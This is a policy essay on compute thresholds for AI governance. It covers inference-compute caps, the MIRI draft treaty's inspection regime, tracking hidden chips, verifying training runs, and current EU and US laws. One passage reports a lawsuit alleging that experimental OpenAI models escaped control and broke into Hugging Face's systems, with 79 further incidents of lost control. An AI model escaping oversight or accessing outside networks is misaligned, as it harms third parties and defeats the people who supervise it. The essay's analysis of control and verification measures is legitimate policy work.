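In an early example from December 2024, the ARC Prize Foundation published results for OpenAI's model o3 on ARC-AGI, a test made up of visual puzzles. With six attempts at each puzzle, o3 scored 75.7 percent. With 1,024 attempts, which took 172 times as much compute, it scored 87.5 percent. A regulator who looked only at training compute would have seen no difference between the two runs. Each further improvement tends to require several times more compute than the last.

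In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues that the consequences depend on where developers use the extra compute. If they mostly use it to run models for customers, the first systems to match human experts may be too expensive to run in large numbers. That would give society more time to adapt, but thresholds based on training compute would lose much of their purpose. If developers use it inside the company, they can let a model think for a long time, train the next model to produce the same results quickly, and repeat. AlphaGo Zero improved at Go in much this way. Ord thinks that for more general models, this process could become a form of self-improvement.

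In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord compared two of OpenAI's charts for its first reasoning model, o1. Raising inference compute a hundredfold improved the model about as much as raising reinforcement learning compute ten-thousandfold. The comparison relies on a company's charts of one model's performance on one test, but it suggests that an agreement which limits post-training to small runs may still let developers improve performance by raising inference compute, which takes a smaller proportional increase.

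Scher and colleagues largely accept this gap in the MIRI draft. They say that it is much easier to check whether someone is creating a new model than to check that an existing one is not doing dangerous work, such as research towards superintelligence. They call the inference methods that began with o1 an early sign that large training runs may matter less. The draft therefore has to take effect before any model is dangerous simply to run.

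### Aguirre's limit on running models

Aguirre is the only one of these authors who limits inference directly. In the *Appendixes* he defines a model's inference compute rate as

inference compute rate = compute used to produce the next output ÷ time since the previous output

Aguirre derives processing speed from the total compute behind each of two outputs, including training. The training compute is the same for both, so it cancels when one total is subtracted from the other. In his essay's executive summary, he writes that limits on operation stop AI from "operating too quickly". He expects that superintelligent systems could work hundreds of times faster than people and combine into groups larger and more effective than any human organisation.

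Processing speed also affects liability. A developer can avoid Aguirre's strictest liability rules by staying below a safe level of compute, which must be at most a tenth of his caps, or 10¹⁹ FLOP/s for inference.

Llama 3.1 405B needs about 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so at 50 tokens a second, a comfortable speed for a chatbot, one copy uses about 4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. Aguirre's cap would allow 2.5 million such copies to work together on a single task. Even if a future model needed 100 times as much compute per token, the cap would allow 25,000 copies. The cap may prevent the most extreme concentrations of AI processing, but it would not keep a system near the scale of a human research team. Limiting a system to 1,000 copies of Llama would require a cap of about 4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, or 41 H100s, which is close to the size of a covered chip cluster.

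A FLOP/s limit also does little to restrict how fast any one copy thinks. A single copy that ran 100 times faster than a chatbot would still use only 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the theoretical speed of four H100s. Memory bandwidth usually limits a copy's speed, because the chips have to read the model's parameters again for each new token. A government worried about an AI hacking into networks faster than people could respond would do better to limit memory bandwidth. The MIRI draft would let inspectors do that, though the stated purpose of the provision is to distinguish inference from training.

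### Whether a speed limit closes the gap

A speed limit caps the compute a model can use per second, but the gains from inference depend on the total compute used. A user who can wait gets the same result from slower hardware. If 16 H100s ran at 20 percent of their theoretical speed, in three days they could use a million times as much compute on one question as Llama uses for an ordinary thousand-token answer. A system at Aguirre's cap could do this in eight seconds. That difference hardly matters to someone designing a weapon or a better training method.

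The same applies to the private use of inference that concerns Ord. At 20 percent utilisation, the largest cluster allowed under *A Narrow Path* could generate about 78 trillion tokens with Llama in a year, five times as much text as Meta trained it on. A developer who wanted to train its next model on the current model's long deliberations would have enough data. To limit that, a regulator has to count the compute used to generate the data towards the next model's training total, as the European Commission already does for data that is not public.

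Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ FLOP deals with the problem better than his speed limit does, because it counts inference as well as training. When an AI agent works on one project for months and keeps building on its own results, each new output depends on all the earlier ones, so the compute counted toward the cap keeps growing. A model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train would reach the cap after running for 104 days at the maximum speed, or for 28 years at 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. It could not legally continue until a person had significantly changed the material it was working from.

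Aguirre does not state this consequence, but it follows from his definitions. It seems valuable because it ties how long an AI may work without human involvement to the power of the system. The weakness is again the word "significant", since a company might have an employee skim the agent's notes every hundred days and change a few paragraphs.

Splitting the work is another way around a speed limit. The 1,024 attempts that o3 made at each puzzle were independent, so OpenAI could have run them in many separate data centres and compared the answers afterwards. Limits on connections do not prevent this, because text needs so little bandwidth that millions of copies could read each other's work over connections far too slow for training. At Aguirre's cap, Llama's total output would be about 120 million tokens per second. A token from its vocabulary takes 17 bits, so this is about 2 gigabits per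 second, less than a tenth of the rate that marks a covered cluster in the MIRI draft.

### The cost to ordinary services

A popular chatbot also runs very many copies of a model, but each serves a different person and works independently. Whether a speed limit affects the chatbot depends on what counts as one system, and Aguirre gives two answers. His definition counts only computation that could have changed a given output. One customer's conversation doesn't affect another's, so the rate for each would be tiny, however many customers there were. But the *Appendixes* also give an approximation for a model in steady use, which uses the speed of the entire cluster. By that measure, a service running on 200,000 H100s would exceed the limit even if all of its users were making everyday requests.

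The narrower definition is the sensible one, and Keep the Future Human supports it in a passage that describes the limited system as connected networks and software. But it is much harder to enforce. Aguirre says oversight could consist of telemetry, meaning automatic reports from the chips, with no access to the data or the models. These reports can show how fast a building is computing, but they cannot easily show whether a million copies of a model are answering a million people or working together on one problem, because the arithmetic looks the same. To tell the difference, an inspector would have to follow the messages between the copies, which could mean reading customers' conversations.

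A limit on hardware avoids this difficulty because it applies regardless of what the copies are doing. Under *A Narrow Path*, a company at the maximum of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s could serve about 50,000 people at once with Llama, assuming 50 tokens a second for each and 20 percent utilisation. A larger service would have to divide its chips among several sites. Because the conversations are independent, this would probably make the service more expensive but not impossible. But a company with several sites could also divide an AI research project among them.

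The MIRI draft would hardly affect the largest services, which could keep running existing models in declared data centres. It would be more inconvenient for organisations that want to run a model themselves. On the same assumptions, 16 H100s could serve fewer than 80 people at once with Llama 3.1 405B, or about 1,000 with a model of 30 billion parameters. A hospital that wanted to keep patient records on its own premises could manage with the smaller model. If it needed the larger one for all its staff, it would have to move the chips to a declared facility or have its own building declared and monitored.

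## How a regulated training run is approved, monitored and checked

Suppose a French company wants to train an 8-billion-parameter language model for hospitals on 2 trillion tokens of text, some of it from patient records. By the standard formula, training will take just under 10²³ FLOP, which is in the middle of the MIRI draft's regulated band. The company rents 256 H100s in a data centre near Lyon, and at 40 percent utilisation the run will take about 11 days. France has joined the agreement and has declared the data centre to the other members.

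### From the declaration to the finished model

Under Article IV of the draft by Scher and colleagues, the French government, not the company, must report the run to the technical body that administers the agreement before training starts. The report must contain all the training code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP. The body's staff may look through the data under supervision, with a log of what they open and safeguards against copying. If they get too little access, they can refuse the run for that reason alone.

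One person reading nonstop would need more than 11,000 years to read 2 trillion tokens, so the staff would have to search the data with software and read samples. They could still find out, for example, whether another AI model wrote much of the text, or whether a supposedly medical model is being trained mostly to program.

An American and a Chinese inspector then come to the data centre, and the run cannot begin until both have approved it in writing. Either may demand changes. Their main task is to compare the training code with a list of approved techniques, which the technical body maintains. The list covers the design of the model, the rule that adjusts its parameters, the selection and generation of data, how the chips divide the work, and the training algorithms. It does not cover methods that do not change the parameters, such as better prompting.

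The list supports the draft's restrictions on research into better training methods. If every run above 10²² FLOP must use familiar techniques, a 10²³ FLOP run next year should not produce a much stronger model than one this year. An unlisted technique in the code would also be evidence that someone had done prohibited research. Because the technical body sees the runs in this band and can evaluate the resulting models, it would notice if methods were improving despite the ban.

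The list will be hard to apply. The code for a large run is long, engineers adjust it constantly, and it is often debatable whether a change is a repair or a new technique. The draft makes this easier by having the technical body approve a set of small changes in advance, which the company reports as it makes them.

Article IV sets no deadline for the inspectors and does not limit their reasons for refusing approval. A Chinese inspector could hold up an American company's run to help a Chinese competitor, although American inspectors could then do the same. France would not have this leverage because the Executive Council, which oversees the technical body, initially consists of only the United States and China. The 30-day rule in the parallel draft would prevent endless delay, but only by letting some runs start unexamined.

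The large number of runs is also a problem. A run at the bottom of the band costs less than $13,000 in chip rental, which might be less than the cost of the inspectors' travel. Large data centres would probably need permanent inspectors. Scher and colleagues point out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two at every commercial nuclear power plant. Their draft also lets the technical body order a country to move its chips to fewer sites if it has too many sites to monitor.

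Once training begins, the technical body may monitor it and ask for checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters saved partway through that testers can run. If testers find "worrisome" abilities or behaviour, the technical body can order the company to pause, and it can extend the order to a class of similar runs in other countries. The draft does not define "worrisome", and it leaves the details of monitoring to an annex that does not exist yet.

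The confidentiality rules are uneven. Inspectors may not take data or storage devices out of the building, but the technical body may ask for checkpoints up to and including the finished model, whose parameters are worth more to many companies than the data. The technical body also shares information about declared runs with the United States and China.

If the French authorities discovered an undeclared run of this size, they would have to report it and stop it, and it could resume only with the technical body's approval. The draft's definitions are harsher than this procedure, since development that breaks the training limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". That assumption makes sense for a government that hides a data centre but is excessive for a university that miscalculated its FLOP, and a final text should distinguish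 the two.

### Exceptions for particular uses

The hospital model might qualify for easier approval. The draft's exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles also apply within the regulated band, where the technical body may give certain activities a presumption of approval. The body's head decides which activities are safe enough, subject to the same American and Chinese vetoes.

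The exception suits self-driving cars because their models take in camera images and put out steering commands. It suits a language model for hospitals less well, because the model has to learn language before it can learn medicine, and most of the text it learns from will have nothing to do with medicine. The result is a small general model with extra medical knowledge. If the exception depends on intended use, many developers will find a medical use for models they already wanted to build. Basing it on the training data would be safer, and the inspectors will have seen that data.

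### Checks before training, during training and inside the chip

The MIRI draft places its most demanding check before training, when there is no model to test. Inspectors who sign off on a run are therefore confirming that it is of a familiar kind and a permitted size, but they can't yet tell whether it is safe.

Dalrymple's 2023 scheme relies more on inspectors, who test the model during training and can pause the run. Their tests can catch surprises that no application form would reveal, as long as the model changes little between tests. In the 11-day hospital run, about 9 percent of the training would happen between daily tests. On 100,000 H100s, the same run would take about 40 minutes and end before anyone had finished the first test. A treaty that adopted this approach would have to schedule tests by compute used, for example after every 10²² FLOP, and make the developer wait for the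 results.

Aguirre's plan would not apply to the hospital run. The run uses a hundredth of the 10²⁵ FLOP at which he would require reporting, and its 256 H100s are too slow to need permission under his hardware rule. The developer of a much larger model would face one of three tiers of duties, depending on how autonomous, general and expert the model was. These tiers place heavier duties on more dangerous models, but someone has to choose the tier before training, which requires predicting what the model will be able to do. Scher and colleagues consider that kind of prediction impossible.

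Aguirre's metered chips, which stop when their licensed computation runs out, would be a second safeguard. If they worked reliably, a developer with permission for 10²⁵ FLOP could not continue to 10²⁶, whereas under the MIRI draft an inspector has to notice the excess and order a halt.

A critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that Plan A describes in detail how governments would see all use of compute but contains no procedure for making decisions. The MIRI draft does have one. Its Executive Council acts only by consensus, each member can veto the technical body's decisions, and in an emergency the head of the technical body can change the thresholds alone for 30 days.

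### Finding the chips

These procedures work only on chips that the inspectors know about. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three problems: keeping monitored chips from being misused, getting newly made chips into monitored facilities, and finding existing chips that someone has hidden.

They think governments could solve the first two problems with existing means, mainly because each has a crude fallback. If inspectors cannot work out what the chips in a declared building are doing, they can cut the power. If governments cannot track a chip factory's output, they can halt its production. Only three companies make the special memory that AI chips need, and only one, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Hidden chips have no such fallback, because inspectors cannot cut the power to a building they have not found.

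The MIRI draft first requires each country to move its clusters into declared facilities within 120 days and submit a register of the chips' locations, types and serial numbers. The country must update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip counts as working until it is destroyed under supervision.

Honest declarations would cover most of the world's capacity quickly, because so few companies own it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that five American companies hold over 70 percent, and that Google alone has the equivalent of about 5 million H100s. How much of the rest inspectors could find depends on the size of the cluster:

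| H100s in one place | Approximate power | Scher and colleagues' estimate | Koopmanschap and Barten's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Easy to find | Hard to conceal, but not impossible |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Probably fairly easy | Satellites can usually recognise the cooling equipment |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Unclear | Cooling looks like that of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Quite difficult below this size | Fits in a 12-metre container |

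*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, recommends satellite images as an independent check on what companies publish. But the smallest data centres these images help find are still considerably larger than those that matter most to MIRI. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program that searched satellite images and found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample, but missed all four smaller ones. They acknowledge that the 10,000-chip figure depends on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

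Electricity records have the same weakness. The world has somewhere between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to visit each one. There are 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary businesses use about that much power.

The MIRI draft requires the declaration of anything above 16 H100s, so inspectors would have to rely on records and testimony across a several-hundredfold range of sizes. Scher and colleagues would have domestic authorities check sales records, interview the technicians who build data centres, and protect and reward whistleblowers. The UN Scientific Advisory Board also recommends protecting whistleblowers, because employees can confirm or contradict what their employer declares. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, neither Aguirre's plan nor *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* includes any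 measure for finding hidden facilities. This is a serious omission because both plans rely heavily on controls built into chips, which existing chips mostly lack.

### Whether 98.5 percent is realistic

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States and China could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, according to *Introducing Plan A*, a summary on Astral Codex Ten by the blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the plan's text. Most of the chips are in data centres the size of small cities, and the two countries would trace the rest through customer records from Nvidia, TSMC and others. Each country would then move its chips to licensed sites that the other could audit.

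A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes a more exact estimate from the plan's supplement on covert projects. If China began diverting chips a year before the deal and the United States carried out the plan competently, China could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing capacity (an 80 percent interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The post itself says that team members had different intuitions and remain very uncertain.

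Alexander takes the estimate to mean that at least 98.5 percent of China's chips would be open to American auditors. The supplement's figures do not support this, because they are shares of the world's capacity, not China's. If China keeps its current share of about a tenth, 1.4 percent of the world's chips would be about a seventh of China's.

Smuggling gives some idea of how well sales records work today. Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, in violation of American export controls. The median estimate of 660,000 is about 3 percent of the world's stock, twice the share Plan A expects to remain missing. The smuggling may well have continued, since Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported in September 2026 that trade data was consistent with more than $3 billion worth of chips reaching China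 through Malaysia.

The 98.5 percent figure could still be right despite this evidence. The Chinese government may know about smuggled chips, which it would have to declare under a deal, and two governments working together could demand records that outside researchers never see. But the evidence shows that records alone would leave a gap. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers could trace 15.7 million of about 20 million chips to the companies that own them. They think better tracing would reduce the untraced number to around a million, or 5 percent of the total.

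Even 1.5 percent of 20 million H100s is 300,000, three times as many as in xAI's 2024 Memphis cluster. The AI Futures Project can tolerate that many missing chips in Plan A because it calculates that a covert project of this relative size would need more than a decade to reach runaway self-improvement, and the deal is meant to achieve its purpose by 2040. Scher and colleagues want a halt that might last for decades. They would restrict research that could help a covert project, which should slow it down, but by the AI Futures Project's reasoning, their longer halt leaves less room for missing chips than Plan A does.

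### Telling training from inference

Inspectors at a declared data centre first have to find out whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones. The physical signs of training are heavy traffic between the chips and, because the chips typically work in step, a regular pattern in their power use. Chips that answer users work more independently. Scher and colleagues propose measuring power, heat and network traffic from outside the chips, and also using cameras, inspectors and the operator's own account of what each group of chips is doing.

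The inspectors can test that account by repeating some of the work. For a declared training run such as the hospital model, they would take one checkpoint, apply the declared code and data, and see whether they arrive at the next checkpoint. Suppose the company saves enough checkpoints to divide the run into 100 equal segments, and the inspectors repeat five at random. This adds 5 percent to the compute, and it is much more likely to expose a large departure from the declaration than a small one. If the company had lied about half of the segments, the inspectors would catch it about 97 percent of the time. If it had lied about only one, they would catch it 5 percent of the time.

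Sampling works much better for a data centre that claims to be doing only inference, because hiding a large training run would require a very large number of false declarations. An ordinary thousand-token answer from Llama 3.1 405B takes about 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. A secret run of 10²³ FLOP would use as much compute as 125 million such answers, so the operator would have to declare 125 million answers it never produced. If inspectors repeated one declared answer in ten million, they would expect to pick about 12 false ones, and the chance of picking none would be about four in a million.

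*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, which its author published as a draft for experts to correct, combines this kind of random sampling with recording devices on the network cables and a separate, isolated place to do the checking. The operator would first have to commit to its records, typically by handing over a short code calculated from each one. Changing a record later would change its code, so the operator could not invent an innocent version after learning which records the inspectors had chosen. The code does not reveal the record's contents.

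Checking a training run by repeating recorded calculations works only if the recordings cover all the traffic and a repeated calculation gives exactly the same result. Chips often add numbers in a slightly different order each time, which changes the rounding, so operators would need software that fixes the order, although this slows the calculations somewhat.

Reinforcement learning is harder to classify, because much of the computation consists of the model generating attempts, which looks like inference. It is also hard to infer a run's purpose from its FLOP count. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* predicts that checking only a model's total training compute, or the split between training and inference, would not be enough to rule out covert development. If so, inspectors will need much more information than FLOP counts to enforce an agreement's limits, even if those limits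 are stated in FLOP.

### The state of the hardware

The simplest monitoring tools, such as cameras and seals, already exist. The International Atomic Energy Agency operates more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and has installed over 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities, and cameras are no harder to install in a data centre. Inspectors could also start using ordinary networking equipment to limit the connections between chips.

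Controls inside the chips are much less advanced. Scher and colleagues think that owners could probably bypass the security features of current chips, so at first inspectors would have to be on site or the chips would have to be switched off. They cite a 2024 estimate that chips able to resist a competent government would take two to five years to develop, with less secure versions possible within months. As of late 2025, they knew of no significant progress and considered the estimate still current. Alexander estimates that the monitoring equipment Plan A needs for its data centres is one to two years away. Both schedules would be too slow in a crisis, which is a good reason to fund the research before a treaty is agreed.

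Checking a chip's location is easier. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, found that it could be done in software for less than $1 million over several years. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. This can show that the chip is not in a forbidden country, but not which building it is in.

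Developers are also learning to spread a single training run over many sites, and they have an ordinary commercial reason to do so. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that, on current trends, the leading cluster of June 2030 would need 9 gigawatts of power. That is as much as nine nuclear reactors produce and more than any existing industrial site uses, so companies may divide the work among several sites. Progress is slower on runs without any central data centre. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that the largest successful run of this kind so far reached about 0.1 percent of the scale of a frontier model, and still used specialised AI chips.

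If the frontier is at 10²⁶ FLOP, 0.1 percent of it is 10²³ FLOP, the size of the hospital run. Training spread across sites is therefore already practical within the MIRI draft's regulated band, though not yet at its strict threshold. The draft counts chips that work together as one cluster, wherever they are, and restricts research into training outside monitored facilities. But Article IV refers to inspectors at "the training facility", in the singular. For a run across five declared sites, inspectors would have to inspect all five and add up the FLOP. The research restriction will also be awkward for companies that want to connect their own declared sites, because doing so relies on much of the same research.

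### Surveillance and trade secrets

After Plan A appeared in July 2026, several critics said that tracking every AI chip would be an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon". Alexander replied that the plan regulates an industry and leaves ordinary people alone. Factories, buyers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections, much as US factories and pharmacies do for medicines such as Xanax. The medicine rules annoy doctors and patients and sometimes cause shortages, but they have not created a police state. He argues that AI chips should be easier to control because fewer and larger companies make them.

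Nobody would need a licence for a laptop. An H100 chip costs about $40,000, and small chips work together so badly that Plan A estimates it would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers to train one frontier model. Alexander adds that people already accept closer monitoring than this. Banks check their customers' transactions, and AI companies review some users' conversations with chatbots. In January 2026 the Trump administration introduced customer and security checks for chipmakers, with hardly any public reaction. This last comparison is weaker than he suggests, because by his own account the checks were part of a policy on selling certain chips to China, whereas Plan A would cover every large data centre in both countries.

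Alexander concedes three drawbacks. First, the chip industry, which is now about averagely regulated, would become one of the most heavily regulated in America. This is a guess, and he notes that an expert he consulted expected a larger change. Second, if production of consumer devices roughly doubled, governments might have to tax the devices until manufacturers redesigned the chips so that they could not train AI. Third, after 2030 the United States and China would stop companies from training new models whose weights anyone can download. Plan A would instead make companies publish their research, so that others with enough compute could build comparable models. Alexander worries that a less idealistic government would adopt the ban without requiring publication.

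The reply is convincing about chips, at least while dangerous training needs so many of them, but it does not cover everything in the MIRI draft, which goes further than Plan A. To enforce the draft's research ban, governments would interview researchers and watch for restricted work among the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the relevant skills, which means surveilling people because of what they know. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse these powers, but argue that the present course is worse because it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. That argument will not reassure someone who doubts that superintelligence is near. As safeguards, they suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries.

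Companies also object that inspection would expose their secrets to competitors and foreign governments. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan. They would let military and other sensitive sites have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors, but acknowledge that countries without such sites might find this unfair.

Plan A would avoid part of the problem by having frontier training centres publish their model designs and training methods, while data centres that serve customers would stay private (80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*). This would make cheating easier to spot, but a company that has spent billions on better methods would be giving them to its rivals.

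The French company might tolerate publishing its methods, but not its patient records. The MIRI draft would let the technical body's staff see those records, with logs and supervision. Checking random samples in an isolated room could reduce how much anyone has to see, but someone still has to establish what the model will be trained on before the run is approved.

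## Compute thresholds in law and current bills

No compute threshold in force in the European Union or the United States prohibits a training run or requires a developer to get a licence. The developer of the French hospital model would probably not have to report its training compute to anyone under current law, whereas the MIRI draft would require written approval for the model from an American and a Chinese inspector.

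The existing thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP trigger duties to disclose information and manage risks. They resemble the lightest form of the regulated tier in the international proposals.

### The laws already passed

| Law | Training compute above | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the European Commission, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents | Duties apply since August 2025, and the Commission can enforce them since August 2026 |
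| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish a safety framework and reports on new models, report incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Illinois has enacted a similar law, SB 315. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

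The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or of learning that the model will reach it. It must then test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The provider may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission may classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The Commission therefore uses compute only to decide which models to look at first, much as Heim and Koessler recommend.

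A developer usually knows how large a run will be before it starts, so the notification may come before training. This makes the European rule very similar to the registration Aguirre proposes at the same level. The developer can start without waiting for an answer. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. Such an order is the closest existing law comes to a prohibition, but it applies to one model at a time and depends on what the Commission finds.

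SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. According to the California State Assembly analysis, catastrophic risk means a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack carried out without human oversight, or a model that evades control. Every developer above the compute threshold must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. According to the California State Senate announcement, companies must report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general can seek civil penalties.

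With SB 53, California chose to require disclosure rather than limit what developers may build, according to Brookings. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi, 2026), explains the reasoning. If lawmakers act too early, they may lock in rules that do not work, but if they wait, people may get hurt. SB 53 is supposed to ease that dilemma by producing evidence for later laws.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that it had failed to secure and monitor models during testing. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports Bonta's account that experimental versions escaped OpenAI's control and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later acknowledged 79 other incidents in which it lost control of models or they accessed outside networks. A report published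 when a model is released comes too late if the model does damage during testing.

The 10²⁶ FLOP threshold is also less suitable than it was. Anthropic says most of its frontier models have used no more than that, so most of them may fall outside the definition in SB 53. A company with one larger model still counts as a frontier developer, but its published framework and reports have to cover only the models that meet the definition. The European threshold is ten times lower and covers far more of the current frontier models.

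### The FRONTIER Act

The United States has no federal statute of this kind. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, as Mollenkamp reported for CQ-Roll Call. The most developed bill is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July with four co-sponsors. It was referred to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page.

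The bill uses California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations and, like SB 53, counts later training towards it. It then sorts developers by revenue and by how much they have spent on AI development over the past three years:

| Tier | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Added duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Report on each new model, report serious incidents |
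| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Register, publish a safety framework, undergo a yearly audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Keep an independent verifier with continuous access |

The bill would license verifiers rather than developers. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would grant licences to organisations that are independent of the industry and have an adequate plan for assessing models. A verifier would judge whether a developer has reduced the risks of its models enough for the expected benefits to outweigh them. This test is much more permissive than the one in the MIRI draft, which lets inspectors refuse a run for any reason.

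The government could still stop a particular model. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says that a verifier who finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewal only after a new finding. At a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day.

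This power covers development as well as release, so it could halt a training run. Unlike a strict threshold, it leaves a large run legal until an official finds a specific danger, which is hard to do before the model exists.

The Under Secretary could also revise the compute threshold, but only upwards. The bill requires the Under Secretary to choose the level that best captures dangerous models and to consider advances in algorithms. Those advances mostly make smaller models more dangerous, which is a reason to lower the threshold. If the bill passed unchanged and most Claude models stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP, covering them would require another act of Congress.

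### The other federal proposals

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act comes closer to a licence. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. Developers above its threshold, again 10²⁶ operations, would have to join a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over material such as code, training data and model weights on request. Nobody could release a model without complying, and the fine would be at least $1 million a day. The condition applies only to release, so a developer could train a model of any size and use it internally. Developers would have to cooperate with the tests but would not have to pass them.

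In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to members of Congress. The draft sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, the same level as in Europe. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), the bill would let the government block a release that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage.

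The draft would cover more models than the FRONTIER Act but give officials less power over them. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, explains that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before blocking a model. The court would not have to defer to the department or the outside evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not tell the court to weigh the harm of not blocking the model. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them. Hashim credits the draft with good rules on company security and with provisions on automated AI research, which he thinks improve on the FRONTIER Act.

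The level of a law's compute threshold therefore indicates very little about how strict the law is. A law with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and weak enforcement powers may restrain developers less than one with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP that lets a Secretary suspend a training run within days.

### Whether the lower threshold would catch small firms

The investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, made the opposite objection to the Anthropic draft. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill as written "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups.

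The definition excludes firms whose models stay below 10²⁵ FLOP, so the objection depends on the word "eventually". A run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $13 million in chip rental by the conversion used earlier. A well-funded start-up can already afford that, and more firms will be able to as chips get cheaper. Sacks is probably right on this point about any fixed threshold.

Fine-tuning could bring much smaller firms under compute thresholds much sooner. The openly available Llama 3.1 405B was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. If a law treated everyone who fine-tunes such a model as the developer of a new frontier model, a firm might be covered after spending $1,000 on compute. Careful wording can prevent this, and the European rule for modified models mostly does.

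Lawmakers can answer the rest of the objection with a spending test, without raising the compute threshold. Under the FRONTIER Act, a start-up that spent $150 million on a single run just above 10²⁶ FLOP would have to report on the model and on any serious incidents. It would not need a safety framework or an audit until its AI spending reached $1 billion over three years and its revenue passed $50 million. But under such a test, a small firm with unusually good methods could build a dangerous model while facing only light rules.

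Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied to the company's critics. He explained that the draft put Anthropic's published policy ideas into legislative language for a few congressional offices, and left out some things the company would like to see in law (reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). The change Hashim reports from the reply concerns the clause overriding state laws, which Cimino called "not precise enough", and not the 10²⁵ threshold.

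### California's new bills

On 7 December 2026 California legislators introduced several bills that would go well beyond SB 53. AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would lower the state's threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises it as SB 53 with real enforcement and evaluators who work inside the companies. The bill would also treat recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, as a catastrophic risk.

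SB 11 would impose an outright moratorium, according to Mowshowitz. It is probably the bill that KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes as a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. If so, it would prohibit a kind of activity rather than training runs above a certain size.

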